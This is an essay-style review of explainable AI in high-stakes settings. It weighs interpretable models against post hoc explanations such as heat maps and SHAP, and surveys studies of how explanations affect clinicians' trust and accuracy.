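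An approximation can match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them, as shown by a dispute about COMPAS, a secret risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race carried weight even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, object that COMPAS seems to depend on age nonlinearly. If a straight line underestimates the scores of the youngest defendants, and one racial group is younger on average, the race term will absorb the difference. Rudin and Carlson report that no evidence for ProPublica's claim remains once analysts allow for the nonlinearity. This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, since age and criminal history are correlated with race. Rudin concludes that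 people should call such approximations summaries of predictions, not explanations.

She thinks saliency maps leave out too much to explain anything. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Both maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

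The developer must also troubleshoot two models instead of one, which Rudin and Carlson call "double trouble". If a heat map highlights the edge of a scan instead of the gland, either the network or the map could be at fault. Biecek and Samek (2024) similarly argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that when heat maps are tested against tumours outlined by doctors, a map that misses the tumour may be a correct explanation of a bad model.

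Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, which staff enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. With three entries, about 3% would. A readable model also lets a judge see what it omits. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

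### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, particularly for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests). Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

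A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list f that minimises

(number of people whom f misclassifies) / n + λ × (number of rules in f)

where n is the number of people in the data and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program relies on theorems that rule out most of them in advance. It finished in under a minute.

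The three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. This suggests that courts gain no accuracy from keeping COMPAS secret. It doesn't suggest that complexity never helps, because COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it.

Her other evidence is more directly about complexity. She cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones for many types of crime. She also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By reading the models, the researchers found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

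Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage with images. She and Carlson describe a compromise called "This looks like that", a neural network that classifies birds by comparing the head, throat and feathers in a new photograph with parts of photographs from its training data. It adds up the similarities and chooses the species with the highest total. A version for prostate scans could show the radiologist earlier scans with known biopsy results, and she could judge whether the resemblance was medically relevant. She still could not follow how the network measured the resemblance, so some of the opacity would remain.

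Nobody has built a transparent model that can summarise a patient's history or answer a doctor's questions about it, as large language models can. Rudin's evidence predates the widespread use of large language models. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports that even among narrower medical tools, transparent models have sometimes struggled to match black boxes on complex tasks.

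Rudin's policy proposals allow for such cases. One would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would give buyers evidence they now lack. A hospital could see whether the prostate network was one or ten percentage points more accurate than an interpretable alternative, and decide whether the difference justified the opacity.

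A model also has to be small for people to read it. Biecek and Samek reject the division of models into transparent ones and black boxes, because a linear model or decision tree with as few as ten parameters can be hard to analyse, and many used in practice have hundreds or thousands. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues showed that even small models can confuse people, so a readable model stops the regress only for somebody who can read it.

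### Explanations as idealisations

Some philosophers reply to Rudin that many scientific explanations are wrong in her sense. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Yet students who learn the law understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who likewise argues that false representations are important to scientific understanding.

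On this view, LIME's linear model is an idealisation too. It is far simpler than the network, and it sets the weights of minor features to zero so that readers can ignore them. It also concentrates on small changes to the input, which are often the ones people can make. A loan applicant may be able to earn slightly more next year, but she can't triple her income. An explanation closer to the network's calculations would be less useful to her.

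The ideal gas law example is a good answer to the claim that an explanation must be perfectly faithful to provide any understanding. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the reliability of explanation methods is unclear, because physicists know where the gas law goes wrong. The van der Waals equation corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in a 22.4-litre container, the two equations give pressures about 0.5% apart. In a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 13% higher than the van der Waals equation does, so a physicist who needs precision will not use it there.

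The radiologist has no second equation she can use to check whether a heat map has simplified too much. Defenders of the idealisation view accept that explanation methods should meet the same standards as other scientific models, such as making successful predictions, and that many current uses may not meet them. Their argument gives researchers a reason to keep improving the methods, but it does not justify the radiologist in trusting what the heat map marks in red.

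### Relying on tests instead of explanations

The remaining way to stop the regress is to deny that people need an explanation before relying on an opaque system. Hatherley and colleagues cite Durán and Jongsma for the view that information about a system's reliability can help users justify accepting or overriding its outputs. Rozario and Čevora go further in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023), arguing that rigorous validation is the only acceptable way to assess a model's performance and biases. They compare it to clinical trials, which lead patients to trust drugs even when nobody can explain how the drugs work.

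Rozario and Čevora's evidence about users consists of anecdotes from projects at the consultancy where they wrote their paper. Some clients came to prefer the explanation to the model, although the explanation was much less accurate, because it was simpler and fitted their existing beliefs. But the case for validation doesn't depend on these anecdotes. A doctor who knows that a system did well in a large, independent trial has a reason to rely on it that she can state and defend. That should satisfy even an internalist, because the grounds for her belief are available to her. She has to trust the people who ran the trial, as she does whenever she prescribes a drug.

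Afroogh and colleagues want such verification to replace explanation as the basis for relying on AI. Qualified experts would certify a system's outputs, and users would rely on that certification, just as patients take acetaminophen (paracetamol) even though its mechanism is not fully understood. Researchers could keep studying how the model works internally, but people could use it before they had results.

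A nurse can use a thermometer without knowing how it works, because somebody has checked it against an independent standard, such as melting ice, which is at 0 °C whatever the thermometer shows. Biopsy results provide a similar standard for the prostate software's cancer score, but doctors may not biopsy patients whose scans look clear, so cancers that the software misses can be left out of the count of its errors.

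Test results also generalize less well for a network than for a thermometer. A mercury thermometer that is right at 0 °C and 100 °C is likely to be about right at 37 °C, because mercury expands smoothly. A network that is right about thousands of scans may fail on images from a new scanner. Drug regulators face a similar difficulty when a medicine reaches patients unlike those in its trials, and Rozario and Čevora note that monitoring continues after a drug's release. A hospital would have to monitor its software in the same way.

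A thermometer can be checked in an ice bath, whose temperature is known. A heat map can be checked in a similar way only when researchers have planted the reason for the network's output, and an ordinary scan has no planted reason. The thermometer comparison therefore supports using a well-tested score without an explanation, but it gives little support for trusting the heat map that comes with the score.

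### Can anyone check an explanation?

Robbins argues that nobody can establish how well an explanation method works. Developers use machine learning to find patterns that people cannot put into words, such as whatever makes a 7 recognisable in thousands of people's handwriting. An explanation has to translate such a pattern into human terms. Nobody can assess that translation because nobody knows the network's language, just as you can't assess whether a German sentence means "have a nice day" unless you know German.

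You could, however, test a translator without learning German. If she translates directions to twenty addresses and you arrive at the right place each time, she is probably competent. Researchers can similarly test an explanation method by using it to predict how a model will respond to altered inputs, or by giving a model a known reason for its output and checking whether the method finds it. Robbins's argument works better for a single explanation, because a method with a good record could still be wrong about which part of an image led to a particular score.

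He also separates outputs that people can verify from those they cannot. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous. But if a hiring program picks someone as the best candidate and she turns out to be an excellent employee, it may still have rejected somebody better. People can't measure the program's reliability as they can a cancer test's, because reasonable employers disagree about what makes a candidate good. They need to know which considerations the program used and how much weight it gave them.

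This limits how far testing can replace explanation. A good test record can justify relying on a black box when its outputs can be checked against an independent standard. Without such a standard, people need the reasons behind the outputs, and they cannot verify the reasons a post hoc method supplies. A readable model has a clear advantage in such cases. For example, an employer who uses a short list of published criteria can argue with colleagues and applicants about whether the criteria are right, without also wondering whether the program applied them.

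### What an imperfect explanation can add

When a user disagrees with a system, even a well-tested one, she may not know whose answer to trust. Suppose a radiologist and her software are each right about 90% of scans, can only answer "cancer" or "no cancer", and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 18% of scans, and each will be right on half of those, so their track records give her no reason to prefer either answer. Hatherley and colleagues, following Maya Krishnan, call this the reconciliation problem. A faithful heat map would resolve the disagreement in the radiologist's favour if it showed that the software had relied on a stray mark.

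Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations as one useful tool among several. They argue that an explanation can help doctors predict how a model's output will change with its input, even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. This functional understanding would help doctors decide how much weight to give the output. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved such predictions. However, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues means that SHAP and similar methods cannot guarantee this improvement. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that explanations have improved decisions in some studies and worsened them in others.

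Defenders of opaque explanation methods accuse critics of a double standard, because people rely on human experts even though experts' explanations often fail to match how they actually reached their judgements. The comparison is only partly convincing. A doctor who gives a poor reason for a diagnosis can answer further questions, and she could lose her licence. Her colleagues also check doubtful explanations, for example by seeking a second opinion. This practice hardly supports relying on a heat map that nobody has checked.

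The defence is stronger when it combines heat maps with other information. Hatherley and colleagues recommend adding what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they involved the people who would use it. Developers could also publish information about the system's reliability, training data and known weak points. A doctor with all this could give a respectable justification for following the software. However, most of it would come from the record of design and testing, and it is unclear how much weaker it would be without the heat map.

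### Questioning a model

The regress assumes that people use explanations as grounds for relying on a model. Developers can also use them to find a model's faults. Biecek and Samek call this "red" XAI and distinguish it from "blue" XAI, which gives users simple explanations so that they can accept or challenge a decision. The names come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to expose its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. They argue that researchers have neglected red XAI, partly because reviewers often expect them to test even specialist tools on ordinary users.

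A developer looking for faults can use a method of uncertain reliability because she can check its suggestions by erasing a suspicious mark and rerunning the network. Robbins allows explanations a similar role in research. An unexpected feature in an explanation of a skin-cancer model could suggest a hypothesis about the disease for scientists to test by other means. Even Rudin says that either an interpretable model or an explanation would have exposed the fault in a network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, a sign of the equipment used.

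The developer is probably too optimistic about that. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues suggesting that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal a spurious correlation that nobody already suspects. She can test for a fault that an explanation points to, but an explanation that looks normal leaves her with nothing to test, even though the fault may still be there. She cannot treat reassuring heat maps as evidence that the network is sound unless she knows how often the method misses such faults.

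The radiologist is less able to test the model. A strange heat map could prompt her to look at the scan again, which requires little trust in the method. But she has a patient to diagnose, and she cannot erase a mark and rerun the network unless the software lets her.

### Explanations as protection for institutions

An organisation may want explanations for reasons that have little to do with understanding its model. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a post about a case study of COMPAS, argues that explanations mainly make decisions easier to defend. A judge who detains somebody with a high risk score can point to scientific support. If she releases him and he commits a crime, she must justify having ignored the score, and she may take the blame alone. An explanation that cites "prior arrests" makes it even easier to go along with the score, because it gives her a simple reason to put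 on record. The post calls this "accountability washing", in which an uncertain prediction becomes an officially acceptable justification.

The radiologist could face the same pressure. The heat map in the patient's file supports her decision if she follows a score of 0.87 and orders a biopsy, but it is evidence against her if she overrules the score and the patient has cancer. This is true whether or not the map is faithful to the model, since nobody who later reads the file is likely to test it.

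A reason can justify a decision without having caused it. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who says he is rejecting an improvement because there is no money, when he is worried about his own position. The lack of money is real and would be a good reason to refuse, but he would still refuse if money became available. A loan applicant who is told she was rejected for "low income" has the same problem if the model actually relied on something else. The bank has a defensible reason on file, but she may spend a year earning more without improving her chances.

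Rudin observed in 2018 that the EU's data-protection rules left it unclear whether an explanation of an automated decision had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If none of these is required, a bank can meet its legal duty with an explanation that misleads the applicant.

The argument about COMPAS comes from a conceptual case study, which did not measure how often judges defer to the score or whether explanations increase that deference. More faithful explanation methods would not solve the problem it identifies, because the incentive to follow the score comes from who bears the blame. Readable models would not remove that incentive either, since a judge can deflect blame by citing a published rule as easily as by citing a heat map. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* therefore recommends combining readable models with a right to contest decisions and real power for judges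 to disagree with the score. A defendant who can read the rule used against him can at least argue that it is a bad rule or that somebody entered his age incorrectly.

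## Do explanations make people trust AI systems more?

The regress argument is about whether an explanation entitles people to rely on an AI system. Whether explanations make people more trusting is an empirical question. The explainability-trust hypothesis, which Kästner and colleagues found in a dozen papers, is that they do. On average, explanations seem to be associated with slightly higher trust, but the results vary widely and many of the studies are weak.

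### Reviews and meta-analyses

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence closest to the radiologist's situation. It reviews ten studies, selected from 778 screened articles, that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. Trust rose in five studies, did not change in three, and varied with the explanation in two.

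| Subject | Participants | How researchers measured trust | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 10 physicians | Questionnaire | Rose |
| Medical images, Taiwan | 295 physicians | Questionnaire | Rose |
| Drug-resistant infections | Number not reported | Clinicians' own reports | Rose |
| Pathology | 6 + 25 pathology professionals | Questionnaire and interviews | Rose |
| Radiography | 86 radiographers | Questionnaire | Rose |
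| Cancer prescriptions | 24 physicians and pharmacists | Interviews | Varied |
| Chemotherapy | 41 physicians and pharmacists | Questionnaire and interviews | Varied |
| Knee images | 13 radiologists | Confidence in their own reading | No effect |
| X-rays | 223 physicians | Questionnaire | No effect |
| Breast cancer | 2 physicians | Score from impression and confidence | No effect |

A count like this gives a study of two physicians the same weight as a study of 223. Elsewhere in the review, Rosenbacke and colleagues call the two-physician study inconclusive, which leaves only two studies with no effect. One of those two, a study of knee images, used radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a stand-in for trust, so it provides little evidence about trust in AI. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and the review's search ended in March 2023.

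Few of the ten studies reported whether the explanation method itself was valid. So when clinicians' trust rose, it was usually in response to explanations that may not have matched the model.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. The paper describes this correlation as moderate in its summary and weak in its text. Weak is more accurate, since differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment where half the users receive an explanation, a correlation of this size means that a randomly chosen user with an explanation will trust the system more than a randomly chosen user without one about 61% of the time. If explanations made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

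The results behind the average also differed a good deal between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Explanations probably raised trust considerably in some settings and had no effect, or lowered it, in others.

A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), examined task performance rather than trust. It found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains in performance. If research on trust follows the same pattern, the pooled correlation of 0.2 may be too high.

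Good studies are scarce even in medical imaging, where researchers have tested explanations heavily. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies (15.7%). The most rigorous of them randomly assigned 118 non-experts to see explanations from one of three methods: counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. The counterfactual images produced the most trust. But every group saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the methods increases trust compared with no explanation.

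### Asking people whether their trust rose

The simplest way to study the question is to show people explanations and ask whether their trust has increased. In the pathology study in the table, 70% of participants agreed that it had, and about 10% disagreed. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, from 2026, used a similar question, with answers from strong disagreement through neutral (0) to strong agreement. Clinicians working through patient cases gave an average answer of 0.40, closer to neutral than to simple agreement. Feature attributions scored highest at 0.54, followed by counterfactuals at 0.37 and rules at 0.30.

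To answer such questions, participants must notice a change in their own attitude and identify its cause. They may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, or mean only that they liked the charts.

It is safer to compare trust with and without explanations. The X-ray study, the largest in the table that varied the explanations, showed 223 physicians some images with annotations and some without, and the annotations had little or no effect on trust. Similarly, in Truss and colleagues' experiment on generated text, the gain in trust was no longer significant when they compared only people who had seen a single version.

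The only larger study in the table, by Liu and colleagues, has a different weakness. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, its 295 physicians were more inclined to trust and use AI if they perceived its results as explainable. But perceived explainability is an opinion about the system. A physician who is enthusiastic about AI may rate a system as both explainable and trustworthy, while a sceptic who saw the same screen may rate it as neither. The two ratings would then be correlated even if no explanation had changed anyone's trust in the system.

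In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a 2026 study, 68 clinicians each read about one of three medical AI systems. They rated a triage system as less explainable than the other two (3.92, against 4.47 and 4.54), but trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly between the systems. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so it may have missed a modest link between explainability and trust.

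### Attitudes and behaviour

Questionnaire answers may not match how people treat a real system. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments on explanations, many of which involved no working AI. Participants read a description of a system, saw a mock-up, or used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person secretly plays the machine. These methods usefully let researchers control how often the "AI" is right. But wrongly trusting a mock-up has no consequences for participants, whereas a radiologist who wrongly trusts her software may miss a cancer.

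Measures can be weak in other ways too. *Describe or Direct?*, a 2026 study in which medical-imaging students drew up staff rosters with the help of AI, used a trust scale that nobody had independently validated and had no comparison group without explanations.

Outside medicine, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants judged claims with the help of an AI system. The system offered a verdict and an explanation, and participants could also consult the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice. They also used the explanations somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence somewhat less (−0.29).

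The first correlation may arise because people who already trust a system have a reason to listen to its explanations, so it doesn't clearly support the explainability-trust hypothesis. People who distrust a system have a reason to go to the sources, as one participant described: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This difference matters for the double black-box problem because the explanation came from the same system as the verdict, while the evidence gave participants something to check the verdict against. The participants who trusted the system most did the least of this checking.

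It is also debatable what the questionnaire measured. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.26 and the same regression coefficients, but interprets the trust scale as a measure of "subjective reliance". If researchers can call the same answers either "trust" or "subjective reliance", a meta-analysis that pools dozens of "trust" scales probably mixes several attitudes.

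### Trust in an output and trust in a system

Researchers also differ in whether they ask people about their trust in a single prediction or in the whole system, and the same explanation can lower trust in one and raise it in the other. Suppose the radiologist's heat map highlights a stray mark in the corner of the scan. She should trust this score less. She might still trust the software more, because she now expects its heat maps to show her when it goes wrong, or she might trust it less, because a network that relies on stray marks has probably learned the wrong thing.

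Trust also varies with the design of the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that trust tended to rise when explanations were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice, and that complex or contradictory ones could undermine it. The two studies in which trust varied were both by a team led by Naiseh. In the first, physicians and pharmacists often skipped explanations because they were long, slowed the decision down or seemed irrelevant. Others read them mainly to confirm what they already thought. In the second, several participants said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some of its decisions took so much effort to understand.

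More explanation can therefore reduce trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, covers 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants per paper. In several of them, explanations increased trust, particularly when heat maps helped people with complex visual tasks. In others, explanations slowed people down, or increased their mental effort when people received several kinds at once. Sometimes trust did not improve.

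Keeping explanations short is a reasonable way to get people to read them, and designers who want to raise trust could conclude that they should do so. But a short explanation leaves more out, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an oversimplified one can give physicians an artificial sense of certainty.

### Explanations that contain no information

People can be persuaded by an explanation that tells them nothing, so an explanation might raise trust in an AI system without teaching anyone how it works. In a 1978 experiment, people waiting at a photocopier usually let a stranger go first if the stranger gave a reason, even if it was only that the stranger had to make copies. This empty reason stopped working when the stranger had many pages to copy, apparently because people then paid attention to what they heard.

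*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested a prototype that recommended food with 30 people, divided into three groups. One group received recommendations without explanations, another received real explanations, and the third received "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but convey no information. The placebic and real explanations seemed to produce similar levels of trust.

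Eiband and colleagues are right to word this finding cautiously. With about ten people per group, their experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, so it might have missed a noticeable increase in trust from real explanations. A poor food recommendation also does little harm, and the photocopier experiment suggests that people may examine an explanation more closely when more depends on it, as a radiologist presumably would.

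The design is valuable even if the result is uncertain, because most experiments have no group with empty explanations. Suppose average trust on a five-point scale is 3.4 without an explanation, 3.8 with an empty one and 3.9 with a real one. Researchers who tested only the first and last groups would report that explaining the model raised trust by 0.5 points, but 0.4 of those points would come from the presence of an explanation and 0.1 from the information it gave about the model. The 90 studies behind the pooled correlation may contain many gains of this kind.

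### Plausible and misleading explanations

People do respond to the content of explanations, but they may be responding to how plausible it seems. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier and then estimated its accuracy. Some saw explanations that made sense to a human, and others saw weaker ones that did not. The second group significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see how often it was right.

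These participants gave more weight to how the explanations looked than to the classifier's record, which was better evidence. Their reaction was understandable, since a classifier that recognises dogs by the surrounding grass will probably fail on a beach. But an explanation can also look odd because the explanation method is poor, or because the model uses a real pattern that people don't recognise. The participants had no way to tell these cases apart, which is the double black-box problem's claim about people.

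The same tendency can make people trust a model too much. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations can raise people's trust in an untrustworthy model. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) points out that when a system is wrong, an explanation of its output may mislead people even if nobody intends it to, and that this is most worrying where people cannot easily judge whether the output is correct. For example, a cancer score is hard to judge before the biopsy.

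Such explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to decide whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some received the AI's predictions with "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but had low faithfulness. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and people tended to stick with their own intuitive choices.

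The task may account for the difference. Most people have opinions about pop songs, so an explanation gives them something to disagree with. In the study by Nourani and colleagues, too, participants could judge for themselves whether an explanation made sense. Whether an explanation gives people a reason to trust or distrust the system then depends on how well it fits their beliefs, even if it is unfaithful. If so, expertise only partly protects the radiologist, because she would probably notice a heat map that made no medical sense but miss an unfaithful one that did.

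### What heart specialists say

Interviews can show why people think they trust a system, but not how common each reason is. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that estimates the risk that a heart-failure patient will soon deteriorate. The interviewees saw three explanations of the same prediction for one patient: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule from Anchors.

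Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. Eleven made positive remarks about how the chart affected their trust, compared with 12 for the counterfactuals and seven for the rule. Ten said the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. One cardiologist noted that it gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as he or she would have expected.

This agreement was partly a product of the study's design. Before the interviews, two experienced cardiologists had checked the case and the explanations for clinical plausibility. The interviewees therefore saw a plausible explanation of a plausible prediction, and most found it reassuring. The check was a sensible precaution, but it meant the study did not test how they would react to a chart that gave most weight to something irrelevant.

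Some of the reassurance went beyond what the explanations contained. Haas and colleagues asked what each explanation showed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, and nine interviewees answered favourably about the SHAP chart. But a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy. The bars could look the same for a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time.

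Trust also did not depend on understanding the explanation straight away. The interviewers briefly introduced each explanation, but seven interviewees were still unsure about some aspect of the SHAP chart, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Six at first misread the table of counterfactuals, taking its rows for successive measurements of one patient rather than separate hypothetical cases. Yet 12 of the 15 interviewees said the counterfactuals helped their trust, so at least three of those who misread the table must have said so.

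Agreement alone did not satisfy the interviewees. The Anchors rule used only two laboratory values, and ten people found it too simple. The internist objected that it restated what doctors already know. An explanation that only repeats the obvious may therefore be plausible but earn little trust.

Five interviewees said that trust in such a system takes a long time to build and depends on continued use. Haas and colleagues conclude that explanations can support this process but cannot replace it, and that clinicians also need a proper introduction to the system and experience with concrete cases. They call for training or built-in guidance that would provide "explanations for the explanations". They thereby accept the second step of the regress, at least for these readers, although a legend under the chart would have cleared up most of the confusion the interviewers met.

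### What psychologists say

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried out a model that reads patients' questionnaire answers and suggests treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The model first combines the answers into scores much like the questionnaire totals the psychologists already use, so its explanations were in familiar terms. Plots also showed each treatment's probability and the model's uncertainty about it.

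The psychologists tried the model on four invented patients, and their trust grew as its suggestions matched their own. One reported trusting it more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both the psychologist and the model might be wrong.

Agreement of this kind is real evidence, but four patients provide little of it. If the psychologist always knew the right treatment, a model that is right half the time would agree on all four patients in about 6% of such trials, so four agreements are strong evidence that the model is better than that. But a model that is right 79% of the time would agree on all four in 39% of trials, and one that is right 95% of the time would do so in 81%, so four patients do little to distinguish a fair model from an excellent one. Agreement shows even less if the psychologist makes the same mistakes as the model, which is a real possibility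 here because the model learned from treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists.

The psychologists had a better reason for trust with the fourth patient. His questionnaire totals were all low, and several psychologists found his case hard to assess. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation highlighted a single answer, in which the patient said he had a phobia. Some of the psychologists had overlooked it. They could check the answer in his record and judge whether it mattered without having to trust the explanation method.

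The psychologists also limited their trust in ways that no explanation would have changed. They were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it reject patients or make diagnoses. All five were troubled that it could not read what patients had written in their own words, which is often the most useful information for a psychologist. They wanted assurance that the model would consider the risk of suicide.

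Neither group of interviewees represents clinicians in general. The German sample came through professional contacts and referrals, and one of the interviewers had helped to develop the prototype. Most of the Danish psychologists already used AI in their private lives. People may also be wrong about why they trust something. The experiment by Eiband and colleagues suggests that an empty explanation can lead people to trust a system, but interviewees are unlikely to give that as their reason.

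Two of the Danish psychologists remarked that they had not seen evidence of the model's validity, and Kelly and colleagues report that willingness to use it in future depended on such evidence. The model had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on patients whose data had not been used to train it, which means that it identified the right treatment for 79% of patients when each of the four treatments counts equally. The interviewers had not shown the psychologists this figure, so the psychologists had formed their trust without it.

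## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

In most experiments, explanations have not made people much better at telling an AI system's right outputs from its wrong ones. They can help when they make an output easy to check, which the usual charts and heat maps rarely do. Several experiments have found that people make better decisions with explanations, but an explanation can improve decisions without making people better at judging whether an output is right.

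### Trusting more and trusting better

Suppose the prostate software can only answer "cancer" or "no cancer" and is right on 80 scans out of 100. Without heat maps, a radiologist accepts 70% of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she gives the opposite one. Heat maps might make her more willing to accept any answer, so that both shares rise to 85%. Or they might help her see which answers are right, so that she accepts 90% of the right ones and only 30% of the wrong ones.

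| | No heat maps | More trust | Better trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Scans on which she ends up right | 62 | 71 | 86 |

With more trust, she is right on nine more scans, but only because she follows a fairly good system more often. She also accepts three more wrong answers, and would have done better to accept every answer, since the software alone is right on 80 scans. With better trust, she is right more often than the software, but she accepts 78 answers, compared with 85 in the middle column. A study that measured only how often she followed the software would therefore count the middle column as the greater success.

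Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews a group of studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but the team never outperformed the AI alone. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so the explanations may simply have persuaded people to follow it blindly.

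To test whether explanations improve judgement, an experiment needs to include wrong outputs and compare people who see each output with its explanation to people who see only the output. Many experiments lack either the wrong outputs or the comparison.

### Explanations that revealed a model's bias

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some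 predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. They were 11.3 points less accurate with the biased model, and the explanations did not reduce this harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted the biased model's use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still went along with the model too often.

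This result suggests that a more faithful explanation method would not be enough to solve the double black-box problem. The clinicians may not have looked closely at the explanations, or they may have seen the highlighted bone and blamed the heat map instead of the model. Jabbour concludes that explanation tools need to communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand.

The experiment used written cases in a survey, so mistakes harmed nobody. Clinicians might look harder when treating a real patient. Nine cases also gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Someone who used the biased model for a month might wonder why it kept highlighting the bones of elderly patients.

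### Experiments with only correct advice

In the X-ray study from the previous section, annotations had little effect on trust but did affect accuracy. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), physicians diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice. Annotations on some of the X-rays showed where the suggested condition was visible. The researchers analysed six of the eight cases, because one patient was healthy and a technical fault had removed the annotation from another.

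Annotations raised accuracy by 5.66% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, and by 3.41% among radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that explanations help non-specialists more than specialists. The two gains are only about two points apart, and on the hardest X-ray the annotations seemed to help the radiologists too.

A more important limitation is that all the advice was correct. A physician who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score, so the experiment couldn't distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. Such studies can show that explanations help people accept good advice, which is useful when physicians would otherwise ignore it, but they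 can't show how explanations affect decisions when the system is wrong.

### What explanations add to predictions

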